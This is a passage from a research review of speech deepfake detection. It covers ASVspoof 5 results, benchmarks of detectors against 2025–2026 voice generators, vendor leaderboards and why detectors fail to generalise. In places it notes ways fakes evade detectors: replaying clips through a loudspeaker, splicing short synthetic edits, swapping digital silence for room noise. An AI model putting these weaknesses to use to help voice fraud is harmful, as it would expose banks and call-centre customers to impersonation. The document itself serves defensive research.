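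Progress in speech synthesis also made detection harder. Within the two new collections, detectors had higher EERs on fakes from neural vocoders than on fakes from older vocoders, regardless of compression. But the human speech in the test had a larger effect, which developers can easily overlook. Google's and Meta's tests of their paired detectors could not have revealed this kind of failure, because they used the same kind of human audiobook recordings as the training data.

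### ASVspoof 5: more speakers and harder attacks

Earlier editions used recordings of about 100 speakers in studio conditions. ASVspoof 5 used audiobook recordings by almost 2,000 volunteers, each with their own room and microphone. Wang and colleagues (2026) report the results for 53 teams. The Track 1 evaluation set has about 139,000 human clips and 542,000 fake clips from 16 attacks, none of which appear in the training or development sets.

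According to *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), all eight training attacks were text-to-speech, while the evaluation set also included voice conversion. Teams in the closed condition therefore had to detect converted speech without having trained on any.

Wang and colleagues explained in 2024 that the people who contributed the attacks also tested them against stand-in detectors. In seven of the 16 attacks, the contributors altered the fakes to mislead a detector, a speaker verifier or both. In the evaluation set only, the organisers passed some of the human and synthetic clips through ordinary compression, a simulated telephone line or the neural codec Encodec.

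In the closed condition, 27 teams beat the better of the two baseline detectors, AASIST. The hardest attack for them was MaryTTS, which had first appeared in the contest nine years earlier. The easiest were two recent text-to-speech systems that can copy a voice from a short sample, so better synthesis did not make an attack harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the result for MaryTTS, but the explanation from 2015 fits. MaryTTS was the only attack in the dataset that joined pieces of recordings, so closed-condition detectors had trained only on fakes with waveforms generated from scratch.

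In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect. Most of the leading open entries used foundation models, which are large self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. A model trained on thousands of hours of human speech may detect an unnatural join even without training on spliced fakes. This explanation is plausible, but the organisers did not test it.

In the open condition, the hardest attack was instead YourTTS, a 2022 voice-cloning system that anyone can download pre-trained in a public toolkit. The typical entry in the top half of the table had a detection cost of 0.33 against it. A detector that accepts every clip has a cost of 1, and a cost of 0.33 corresponds to error rates of about 11% if the two kinds of error are equally common.

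It is less clear why YourTTS was so hard to detect, and Wang and colleagues offer no explanation. YourTTS came pre-trained on speech from outside the contest, which may have made its output differ from the fakes used to train the detectors. It was not the newest generator, so newness can't explain the difficulty.

In the closed condition, detectors did considerably worse on deliberately altered fakes than on ordinary ones. Foundation models narrowed this gap but did not close it. Clips that had been through the Encodec codec showed the same pattern. On these clips, the best entry in the closed condition had a cost of 0.35 and the second best had 0.55. In the open condition, the typical entry in the top half had a cost of 0.26, and the top three were below 0.2.

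The trouble with Encodec raises the question of what should count as fake. ASVspoof 5 treats a clip as fake only if text-to-speech or voice conversion produced it, so a human recording that has passed through a neural codec still counts as bona fide. Because such a recording can carry much the same traces as a fake, Wang and colleagues argue that the field needs to rethink its definition of a fake.

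### Detectors joined to speaker verification

Track 2 counted three kinds of error in a single cost:

cost = 1.58 × (share of genuine customers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of other people accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted)

A system that lets everyone in scores 1, and lower scores are better. The best closed entry scored 0.28 and the best open entry 0.07. If all three error rates were equal, they would be about 11% for the closed entry and 3% for the open one.

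Leading teams put most of their effort into detection. The winner of the open condition combined 12 detectors with a single speaker verifier. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that better detection of fakes would help more than better speaker recognition. The winning scores come from large combinations of models, which would need more computing power to run on every call than the small networks that Google and Meta built.

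### Good ranking, bad decisions

T45, the detector that accepted every clip at the preset threshold, was the top-ranked open entry in Track 1. Wang and colleagues varied the assumed share of fakes from 0.1% to 99.9% and recalculated the threshold each time. Over much of this range, T45 either accepted or rejected every clip, so it was no more useful than having no detector. It was useful only in a narrow part of the range. The calibrated entry, T27, did well throughout.

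Converting each score s to log(s / (1 − s)) fixed most of this. The formula turns a score of 0.9 into about 2.2 and a score of 0.1 into about −2.2. The preset threshold of −0.64 then corresponds to an original score of about 0.35, and the detector starts rejecting clips that score below that.

Several other leading entries in the open condition shared T45's weakness. In the closed condition, the entry that best separated human from synthetic speech did not make the best decisions at the preset threshold. There were signs of this threshold problem as early as the 2015 edition. Its organisers ranked entries by averaging a separate EER for each attack, which in effect gives each attack its own threshold. When Wu and colleagues recalculated the EER with one threshold for all ten attacks, it rose by an average of 65%.

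Rescaling scores works when the new clips resemble those used to set the scale. In 2021, human speech from new sources scored lower than familiar human speech, so even a carefully calibrated threshold based on the familiar recordings would have flagged many of the new speakers as fake.

### The leading detectors on other datasets

After ASVspoof 5, the organisers invited the five best open teams in Track 1 to run their detectors on other collections. Four agreed, and T45 was not among them. Each detector scored 3,000 human clips and 3,000 fakes from each of six sources. One source, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake speech by 58 celebrities and politicians, collected from social networks and video platforms. The table gives the EERs.

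| Test data | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, online audio | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Every EER outside ASVspoof 5 was above 10%, except T43's on In-the-Wild. These rates are also calculated at the ideal threshold for each dataset, so a bank or newsroom that used one threshold throughout could expect worse results.

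Most of the test data in the table are older than the detectors, so the results don't mainly show old detectors failing on newer generators. The 2015 fakes come from methods that were already well known a decade ago, and the best entry of that year had an average EER of 1.2% on them. The best entry of 2019 had an EER of 0.22% on that year's attacks, while these four detectors range from 16% to 27% on the same attacks. The earlier entrants had training data from the same source as the test, which evidently helped more than five years of progress in detection did.

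King describes speech from a kind of generator that is new to a detector as a fundamental problem. The table suggests that detectors can fail not only on new generators but also on old ones that their developers left out of the training data, and on human speech recorded in an unfamiliar way. An EER alone does not distinguish between these failures.

### Does more training data help?

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained one detector, a wav2vec 2.0 model with a small classifier on top, on different combinations of ASVspoof training sets. They tested each version on 14 datasets, and the table gives some of the EERs. DFADD contains fakes from diffusion and flow-matching models, two recent families of generator. Codecfake contains fakes made with neural codecs, and ADD is another series of detection contests.

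| Test data | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on 2015 and 5 | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 12.3% | 10.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 11.7% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 3.9% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 19.6% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| DFADD | 21.0% | 15.9% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Codecfake | 36.5% | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
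| ADD 2022, first track | 31.5% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| All 14 datasets pooled | 26.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 14.1% |

Training on newer data clearly helped. The EER on DFADD fell from 15.9% with the 2019 data to 1.5% with the ASVspoof 5 data, which include fakes from diffusion models. This is the best evidence in the experiment that detectors go out of date as generators change, and that retraining can restore their accuracy. But the ASVspoof 5 data also have far more speakers and recording conditions, so the newer fakes may not explain all of the improvement.

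Adding data was less dependable. Training on the 2015 and ASVspoof 5 data together gave the lowest pooled EER, and adding the 2019 data raised it. On Codecfake and the ADD track, ASVspoof 5 alone did better than any combination in the table, but its EERs were still above 20%. Choosing data carefully may help more than collecting more of it. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which detectors trained without redundant and unreliable clips matched or beat those trained on everything, and did better on unseen attacks.

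The simple wav2vec detector, trained on ASVspoof 5, did better on In-the-Wild than the four contest leaders, with an EER of 2.5% against their 6.9% to 14.7%. It did worse than the leaders on ASVspoof 5 itself, with an EER of about 10.6% against their 3% to 4%. The comparison is rough because the tests used different selections of clips, but the results are consistent with teams having tuned their detectors to the contest in ways that made them somewhat worse elsewhere.

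Foundation models have brought the largest improvement in the contest's history. They made every type of attack in ASVspoof 5 easier to detect, and after the 2021 contest they cut the best EER on that year's online-audio task from 15.6% to 2.9%. Wang and colleagues still conclude that current detectors overfit to the traits of particular datasets, and none of the training combinations they tried gave acceptable error rates on all 14. They also worry that the leading entries have become similar, differing mostly in how teams alter the training clips and combine their models. For future editions they want more languages, speakers and recording conditions, because every edition so far has used English and ASVspoof 5 consists of people reading books aloud. They may also rank entries by a measure that penalises poor calibration, under which T45 would not have come first.

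## How well do detectors recognise the voice generators of 2025 and 2026?

Detection of recent voice generators depends mostly on a detector's training data. Detectors trained on older fakes, or on only a few generators, often do little better than guessing on recent systems. Detectors trained on dozens of generators, including recent ones, catch more than 90% of the synthetic clips from most of these systems when the recording is clean. But even these detectors miss many fakes that have been re-recorded through a loudspeaker, posted on social media or spliced into a genuine recording.

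### Older detectors on newer generators

In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published detectors, without retraining them, on 53,628 clips in English and Spanish. They made 4,600 fakes with seven text-to-speech systems from 2025 and three voice conversion systems from 2023 to 2025, then made ten altered copies of each fake, for example by compressing it as an MP3, adding background noise or speeding it up. The 3,028 human clips came from English audiobooks and Spanish speeches in the European Parliament. The generators, the Spanish speakers and much of the processing were probably absent from most of the detectors' training data.

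The best detector had an equal error rate (EER) of 29.0%, and the other seven ranged from 39.2% to 57.9%. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector with a higher EER tends to rate fakes as more human than real speech. Results were similar without the altered copies of the fakes, with a best EER of 26.7% and the others between 39.9% and 54.4%.

The figures for individual alterations are hard to interpret because Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes. Heavy white noise lowered the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 17.4%, while MP3 compression raised it to 48.4%. Noise may have helped because the detector treated it as a sign of fakery and only fake clips had noise added. On a bad telephone line, genuine callers' speech would be noisy too.

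The best detector was trained on ASVspoof 5, which may have helped because that dataset's human speech also comes from audiobooks. This can't be the whole explanation, since another detector trained on ASVspoof 5 and built on wav2vec 2.0 had an EER of 51.5%. The hardest generator to detect was Seed-VC, a voice conversion system, for which every detector had an EER of at least 41%.

In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) reported lower error rates that also varied widely. They had three generators read 4,000 lines from everyday English dialogues. Dia2 produces speech continuously as a conversation unfolds, Maya1 is a language model that predicts codec codes, and MeloTTS is a small system based on VITS, a design from 2021. The table gives the EERs of three detectors built on large pretrained speech models.

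| Generator | Whisper-MesoNet | XLS-R-SLS | SSL-AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dia2 | 27.20% | 7.07% | 9.18% |
| Maya1 | 35.95% | 17.60% | 19.57% |
| MeloTTS | 17.05% | 27.10% | 23.25% |

MeloTTS has the oldest design of the three but was the hardest for two of the detectors.

These EERs overstate how usable the detectors would be at a bank that wanted to let through only 1% of fakes. When set to that limit, XLS-R-SLS flagged 16% of human speech as fake in the Dia2 test and 85% in the MeloTTS test.

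Singh and colleagues all work for UncovAI, and they also tested the detector that the company sells. Its F1 scores on the three generators were 0.985 to 0.999. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. They gave no EER for this detector and did not say whether it had been trained on speech from these generators. They also did not identify the source of the human speech, so only some of the detectors might have been trained on speech recorded in similar conditions.

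### New generators, new speakers and new recordings

In *TwinShift*, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained four small detectors, including RawNet2 and AASIST, on human speech from 50 people and fakes from F5-TTS, a recent voice-cloning system. They then tested the detectors on new speakers and a different generator, HierSpeech++, both separately and together. All the human speech came from one collection. The table gives the average EERs.

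| Generator in the test | Same speakers as in training | New speakers |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, used in training | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| HierSpeech++, new | 39.6% | 54.8% |

The detectors' performance fell far more when the generator changed than when the speakers changed. Like Meta's Voicebox detector, each had been trained on speech from a single generator, so a detector released with one generator may not recognise speech from another.

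In the main TwinShift benchmark, however, detectors handled new generators much better when the human recordings came from the same collections as in training. The benchmark has six generators, each paired with its own set of human speakers. For three of them (MeloTTS, ParlerTTS and ElevenLabs), the human recordings came from the same two collections. Detectors trained on one of these three and tested on another usually had EERs below 5%, and the highest was 16.8%, even though the generator and the speakers were new. When the same detectors were tested on the other three generators, whose human recordings came from elsewhere, the EERs ranged from 22% to 84%.

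Hong, Chung and colleagues attribute such failures to the change of generator and speaker, but the source of the human recordings also changed. The pattern resembles ASVspoof 2021, where unfamiliar human speech caused most of the errors. Detectors trained on a generator called OZSpeech had EERs as high as 98% on the other pairings, a level at which reversing every verdict would make a detector more accurate.

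Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger detector in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They combined AASIST with XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, and trained the detector on Mandarin speech from 30 people and three generators. Its EER was 0.83% on ten new speakers and the same generators, but 24.84% on eight other text-to-speech systems, most of them closed or available only as demonstrations. The second test had only 326 clips, 157 of them human, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 32%.

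The same detector had EERs of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from ASVspoof 2021. The language and the generators were both new to it, but the generators were several years old. After training on three Mandarin systems, the detector therefore recognised older English fakes fairly well but did poorly on speech from recent commercial generators.

Noise was easier to deal with than new generators. Strong background noise raised the EER on familiar generators from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on artificially degraded clips brought it down to 2.55%. Developers can't prepare for a future generator in the same way, because they have no speech from it to train on.

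### What broader training data achieves

For *AUDETER*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a fake version of each human recording with each of 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, producing about 3 million fake clips. The human speakers were celebrities, volunteers, members of the US Congress and audiobook readers.

Training on part of this collection cut one XLS-R detector's EER on In-the-Wild, the 2022 set of celebrity and politician clips, from 7.46% to 1.87%. Because In-the-Wild predates the generators of 2025, this result is little evidence of how well the detector recognises them. Wang, Huang and colleagues say that the synthesis methods in In-the-Wild do not overlap with those in their own collection, but this is hard to verify because nobody recorded which generators made the In-the-Wild fakes.

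In a more informative experiment, they trained detectors on five text-to-speech systems and five vocoders, then tested them on the remaining systems and on human speech from audiobooks, none of which had appeared in training. The XLS-R detector had an EER of 1.8%, compared with 22.0% for the version its developers had released. RawNet2, which has no pretrained speech model, had an EER of 28.4% after the same training. Broad training data helped much more when the detector had a large pretrained model.

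Variety in the human speech also mattered. When Wang, Huang and colleagues used all the generators but only the volunteers' recordings, the XLS-R detector's EER on In-the-Wild was 12.1%. Adding the Congress recordings and their synthetic versions reduced it to 4.2%.

But training on AUDETER raised the same detector's EER on DFADD, the collection of fakes from diffusion and flow-matching models, from 7.5% to 22.8%. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute this to generators with very distinctive traces, which can dominate training and keep the detector from learning more general clues. To counter this, they first trained a second XLS-R detector without the two most distinctive generators, then added those two while discouraging changes to its predictions on the others. Its EER fell from 27.7% to 6.3% on DFADD and rose from 2.0% to 2.3% on In-the-Wild.

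Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, also found that the choice of data matters more than the amount. Their method gives each combination of generator and human source roughly equal weight, so that the largest datasets don't dominate. Training on 200 hours selected this way gave an average EER of 2.77% on ten test sets, compared with 3.29% for training on all 6,400 hours. In a separate experiment, training on 2,500 clips from each of 16 generators produced a better detector than training on more clips from each of fewer generators.

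They then trained a larger detector on 12,000 hours of speech, including new fakes from seven recent generators. They tested it on clips from nine commercial services, with 2,500 in English and 2,500 in Chinese from each, and compared it with a published detector that has about twice as many parameters and was trained on 74,000 hours. The table gives the share of fakes each detector caught.

| Service | Published detector | Huang and colleagues' detector | Huang and colleagues' detector, English only |
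|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 85.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| MiniMax | 76.5% | 91.9% | 87.7% |
| ElevenLabs | 81.9% | 86.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 | 39.9% | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| Average of all nine | 86.3% | 96.0% | 93.8% |

The improvement on MiniMax from 76% to 92% is between two separately built detectors, so it doesn't show how much one detector gained from an update. The test also contained no human speech, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Excessive flagging is unlikely to explain the newer detector's higher score, because it also had a lower average EER (1.65% against 3.94%) on eight public collections that include human speech.

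Even so, the newer detector missed almost a quarter of the English clips from Qwen3 and more than a sixth of those from ElevenLabs. But it caught 98.2% of Qwen3's Chinese clips, so a buyer can't assume that a detector that recognises a service's clips in one language will do as well in another.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, similarly credit their detector's strong results on a public leaderboard to varied sources, balanced sampling and altered copies of the training clips. They deliberately avoided a complex network design.

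### Commercial detectors and who tests them

The Podonos benchmark appears to show a wide gap between commercial and open detectors. In its first ranking of eight systems, Resemble AI was right on 98.1% of clips, Aurigin AI on 96.8%, Hive on 83.5% and Reality Defender on 71.3%. Four older open models scored between 48% and 63%. Resemble sells both a voice generator and a detector, and its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results* promotes its first place in the ranking.

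Podonos ran the test on a fixed set of 4,524 clips in six file formats and kept the correct labels private. Companies like Resemble are potential customers for Podonos's evaluation services, and it is unclear who paid for the test or whether any of the ranked companies is a customer.

Keeping the labels private is better than letting the vendor choose the test set, but it doesn't rule out tuning a detector to the test. Podonos invites developers to submit a file of their detector's predictions for scoring, so they can have the audio without the labels. They could study the clips that are difficult for their detector and submit again. A company that sells a generator has a further advantage if that generator made some of the fakes, because the company can use it to produce unlimited training examples.

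Resemble's detector also came first in DFBench's *The Speech Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025*, with 96.7% accuracy, which supports the company's claim that its detector is strong. However, it flagged 5.6% of human clips as fake in that benchmark, compared with 2.5% in the Podonos test. At the higher rate, the call centre with 10 cloned calls among 10,000 would get about 560 false positives.

*Speech DF Arena* (2026) describes an academic leaderboard that covers 14 datasets. According to Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026), Modulate's detector ranked first on that leaderboard by average EER on 19 August 2026, at 1.1%, and Resemble's ranked third. These error rates are very low for so many datasets, but developers have had access to much of the data for years, so a good score doesn't show that a detector can recognise speech from a newly released generator.

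The best detector also depends on the use. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top tier audio deepfake detection accuracy* reports that Podonos recommended Aurigin for content moderation, because it rarely flagged human speech as fake, and Resemble for fraud screening, because it missed few fakes. Reality Defender's low accuracy came mainly from false positives. A different threshold might have raised its accuracy considerably, but the published figures don't show by how much.

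Commercial detectors outperform open ones partly because their training data is more recent. Many of the open models in these rankings were trained on ASVspoof 2019 or similar collections. Huang and colleagues' research detector, trained on newer and more varied speech, caught 96% of the fakes from commercial services. That figure can't be compared directly with a Podonos score, but it is far higher than the older open models achieved.

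Among detectors that use a pretrained speech model, larger ones are not always more accurate. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average EER of 1.51% on three older datasets for a detector built on a small version of Whisper, a speech recognition model. This is about 60% lower than the error rate the paper gives for Resemble's 3-billion-parameter detector. Huang and colleagues' 300-million-parameter detector caught more of the ElevenLabs clips than their billion-parameter version.

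### Where the strongest detectors still fail

By November 2026, Resemble had lost first place on the Podonos ranking to Neural Defend, another company that sells detectors. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* that Neural Defend's detector classified 99.93% of the Podonos clips correctly, the best result among 28 systems. They work for the company, but they tested the detector on the complete test sets of ten public benchmarks, totalling 5.6 million clips, and published its failures in detail.

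| Test audio | Fakes caught | Human speech flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 99.94% | 0.16% |
| EchoFake, original clips | 99.84% | 0.06% |
| EchoFake, replayed clips | 57.6% | 0.6% |
| Social media clips in 14 languages | 78.8% | 4.3% |

EchoFake uses 11 voice-cloning systems released from 2023 to 2025, and the detector caught almost all of their speech in the original clips. This is the strongest evidence that a current detector can recognise recent generators. It is less clear how many of these systems were new to the detector. Selvarajan and colleagues did not adjust it for any benchmark, but it may already have been trained on speech from the same systems.

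On ASVspoof 5, its EER was 0.14%, compared with 2.59% for the best entry in the original contest. Nearly half of the 302 fakes it missed came from YourTTS, the generator on which the contest's leading open entries had performed worst.

The detector's performance fell sharply when people played the EchoFake clips through loudspeakers and recorded them again, and it missed more than four in ten fakes. A fraudster could replay a clip this way by holding a laptop next to a telephone. Performance also varied with distance and equipment. The detector caught only 44% of fakes recorded 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker and 38% of those recorded with wired earbuds.

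The social media clips came from seven platforms, and the generators were unknown. The detector's EER was 11.05%, far better than the best published detector's 27.65%, but its performance varied a great deal by language. It caught 97% of the Spanish fakes, 57% of the Portuguese ones and 23% of the Russian ones, although there were only 44 Russian fakes. In a different benchmark, it flagged 22% of genuine Polish recordings as fake.

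With the error rates from ASVspoof 5, the call centre's detector would catch all 10 cloned calls and wrongly flag about 16 genuine ones, so almost 40% of its alarms would be correct. With the error rates from social media, it would catch about 8 cloned calls and wrongly flag about 425 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

Short edits were the hardest to detect, as they had been for Meta's Voicebox detector. In one benchmark, a language model rewrote part of a sentence and a voice generator spoke the new words in the original speaker's voice. The detector caught 95% of the edited clips that were at least half synthetic, 27% of those that were 10% to 25% synthetic, and 4% of those that were less than 10% synthetic.

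Lowering the threshold would catch few of these fakes. Selvarajan and colleagues found that on replayed, edited and social media audio, the detector usually rated the fakes it missed as very likely human. They recommend that reviewers check recordings segment by segment when a single altered phrase could matter.

Training aimed at replayed speech helps. *ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that judges separately whether a person or a machine produced the speech and whether it has been replayed. Its EER was 3.05% on the part of EchoFake with new speakers, generators and replay conditions, compared with 11.86% for the dataset's original baseline. This result can't be compared with Neural Defend's on EchoFake, because He and colleagues count replayed human speech as an attack, while Selvarajan and colleagues count it as human.

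He and colleagues' detector did much worse on ReplayDF, another collection of replayed speech, where its F1 score for replayed fakes was only 0.40. They also recorded about 185,000 replayed fakes in Chinese, using 22 generators and 90 combinations of loudspeaker and recording device. After training on part of this collection, the detector had more trouble with new devices than with new generators. It correctly identified 97% of replayed fakes from new generators, 83% of those from new devices and 74% when both were new.

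Most of the gain on the Chinese recordings came from the training data. A public detector that had not been trained on the collection identified 55.4% of the replayed fakes overall. A more conventional detector trained on the same clips as He and colleagues' design identified 84.2%, and their design identified 85.4%.

### Does retraining close the gap, and how quickly?

Retraining on broad, recent data reduces detectors' errors on new voice generators. In the AUDETER experiment with generators left out of training, it cut the EER from 22.0% to 1.8%, which suggests that some of what a detector learns carries over to generators it wasn't trained on. The remaining errors on Qwen3 and ElevenLabs show that it doesn't carry over reliably to every new generator. Each update also needs testing on older fakes and on human speech, since the AUDETER detector got worse on DFADD, and AI or Not's update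 for NPR made it flag more real voices as fake.

None of these tests measured how long a detector lags behind a new release. Measuring that lag would require testing a detector on a generator's speech on the day the generator is released, and again after every update until the error rate returned to its earlier level. Hong, Jiang and colleagues write that new architectures appear every month and that retraining takes "months or years", but give no data for either figure.

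The published results give only rough limits on how long detectors lag behind new generators. By November 2026, about one to three years after EchoFake's generators were released, Neural Defend's detector could recognise almost all the clean speech from them. It may have been able to do so much sooner. But ElevenLabs' classifier still didn't cover the company's newer models in 2026.

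## Why do detectors miss speech from generators they were not trained on?

Much of what a detector learns is specific to its training data. It may rely on traces of a particular codec, accidents in how a dataset's makers prepared their clips, or signs of processing that human speech now carries too. Researchers have tested each of these causes, but they disagree about whether broader training can fix the problem. Visar Berisha and two colleagues argue that new conditions will always multiply faster than anyone can collect data.

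### Traces of particular codecs

Generators that predict codec codes use the codec's decoder to produce the final audio, which leaves traces in the speech. *CodecFake* (2024) describes an easy way to train detectors on these traces, by passing human recordings through codecs and labelling the results as fake. Detectors trained on ASVspoof data performed poorly on speech from codec-based generators. Training on the codec-processed recordings lowered the EER on VALL-E speech to 0.4%. None of those training fakes came from a text-to-speech system, so the detector must have learned to recognise the codec, as King also concludes.

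In *CodecFake+*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how far such training transfers. They passed recordings from the VCTK corpus through 31 codec models, trained a separate detector on each one's output, and tested the detectors on 17 codec-based generators. A detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 18.9% on this test. Only six of the 31 codec-trained detectors did better, and the best two had EERs just below 14%.

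One of the generators, MaskGCT, has an encoder (which turns sound into codes) based on the codec DAC and a decoder like the one in another codec, Vocos. This let Chen and colleagues test which part matters. The table gives EERs on MaskGCT speech, with ranges where they tried two settings of a codec.

| Fakes used in training | Part shared with MaskGCT | Test on VCTK voices | Test on other recordings |
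|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGCT speech | All | 0% | 12.3% |
| Vocos | Decoder | 0.3–0.4% | 8.0–11.1% |
| DAC | Encoder | 22.5% | 56.9% |
| EnCodec, DAC's predecessor | Similar encoder | 12.9–37.2% | 27.1–38.2% |
| FACodec | Neither | 22.8% | 3.8% |

Training on a codec with a decoder similar to MaskGCT's helped a great deal, but training on one with a similar encoder did not. Even the detector trained on MaskGCT's speech did worse when the source recordings changed, with its error rate rising from zero to 12.3%. The best detector on the new recordings was trained on FACodec, which has neither a similar encoder nor a similar decoder. Chen and colleagues suggest that FACodec helps because it handles words, voice and intonation separately. This is only a guess, because they tested one generator and the results differed so much between the two sets of recordings.

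Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, saw a similar effect with complete generators. They trained two detectors on four codec-based generators and tested them on two new ones. The EERs were 7% and 9% on Chatterbox, an open generator from Resemble AI, but about 24% on Llasa. They attribute the difference to the fact that Chatterbox turns speech into codes with the same component as one of the training generators, while Llasa's codec was absent from training.

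### Silence as a clue

Detectors can also learn clues unrelated to how synthetic speech sounds, such as the long pauses around human recordings that Liu and colleagues noticed in ASVspoof 2021. The 2019 data have the same flaw. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the length of each clip's opening silence. The network had an EER of 15.1% on the 2019 evaluation set, and 17.4% and 19.9% on the two synthetic-speech tasks of the 2021 contest.

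Removing the silence made proper detectors much less accurate. When Müller and colleagues trimmed it from the training clips, RawNet2's EER on the 2019 evaluation set rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Another network, trained on untrimmed clips, went from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed only the test clips. A flaw in the dataset accounts for only part of these increases. Trimming also removes a legitimate clue, because recorded silence contains faint room and microphone noise that a generator may fail to imitate.

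The development set has the same attacks as the training set, while most attacks in the evaluation set are new. With silence left in, one of Müller and colleagues' networks had EERs of 0.15% on the development set and 7.5% on the evaluation set. With silence trimmed, the rates were 0.7% and 26.3%. The network could still detect familiar attacks without silence, but silence had made it seem much better at detecting new ones. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) similarly reports that retraining on speech without silence greatly reduced errors on the development set, but that detectors still had trouble with high-quality fakes from unknown systems.

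A forger can easily defeat a clue like this. King describes an attack that replaces the pure digital silence in a fake with recorded room noise. Developers can also stop a detector from learning the clue by trimming silence from the training clips. King cites a 2024 detector that achieved a leading result on the 2019 data after its developers did this. But developers have to notice a shortcut before they can remove it, such as the difference in loudness between human and fake clips in another contest's data.

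### Human speech that carries the same traces

Codec traces are an unreliable sign of fake speech because calling apps can also use neural codecs to compress human speech. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed the human and fake clips in three older collections through seven neural codecs and tested seven published detectors on the results. One detector, XLS-R-2B, had been trained on codec-processed human speech labelled as fake. On the 2019 collection FoR, its EER rose from 1.0% to an average of 51.2% after the neural codecs. With MP3 and similar formats, its EER was 1.1% at a high bitrate and 36% at the lowest.

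Abdullah and colleagues conclude that such detectors often mistake compressed human speech for fakes. Their EERs don't measure this directly because they compressed both human and fake clips. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compressed only the human clips in one test and only the fakes in another. At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec mostly made the detector AASIST mistake human speech for fakes, while X-Codec mostly hid the traces of the fakes. A bank that lowered its threshold to stop flagging customers who use one codec could therefore let through more fakes sent through another.

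Noise removal causes similar errors. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) tested a wav2vec-based detector trained on ASVspoof 2019. It flagged 82% of human recordings as fake after they had been through speech enhancement tools. The same threshold was used for every dataset, so one chosen for enhanced speech might have worked better.

The same detector classified only 2% of the clips in the WaveFake collection correctly, but this figure depends on whether a human recording that has been through a vocoder counts as fake. Zhu and colleagues count such a recording as real because its words and speaker are unchanged. Barrington and colleagues counted WaveFake clips as fake when they tested ElevenLabs' classifier.

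Xiao and colleagues compared labelling codec-processed human speech as real and as fake when training detectors. One detector had an EER of 24.5% when the human clips in the test had been through EnCodec. Adding EnCodec-processed human speech to its training data and labelling it as real cut the EER to 6.6%, and the detector remained just as good at catching MARS5, a generator that uses EnCodec. Labelling the same speech as fake instead raised the EER to 36.8%.

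However, labelling codec-processed human speech as real can make detection worse. Mimi is a codec designed mainly for generating speech, and the CSM generator uses it. When Xiao and colleagues labelled Mimi-processed human speech as real, the equal error rate (EER) on CSM rose from 7.5% to 14.3%.

### The coverage-debt argument

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that developers can't solve the problem by fixing one gap at a time. A recording depends on the generator, codec, device, room, speaking style, language and more. The number of possible combinations is the product of the options for each, while collecting data only adds to the existing data. The paper calls the growing shortfall "coverage debt".

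Suppose there are 10 generators, 8 codecs, 6 devices and 5 languages, which make 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 2,400 combinations. A developer who wanted 100 fakes of each combination would need 240,000 clips. One new generator would add 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 combinations, which require 24,000 more clips, and one new codec would add 300 combinations. An attacker needs only one combination that the detector handles badly. Berisha and colleagues therefore argue that security depends on a detector's worst performance rather than its average.

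In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) paired fakes from each of 164 generators with each of nine collections of human speech and calculated a separate equal error rate (EER) for every pair. The best of their three detectors had an average EER of 8%, but the average was 64% when they took only the hardest generator for each collection. The EER also depended on the human speech, averaging 1% across all generators for people reading news-style sentences and 14% for meetings recorded with a distant microphone.

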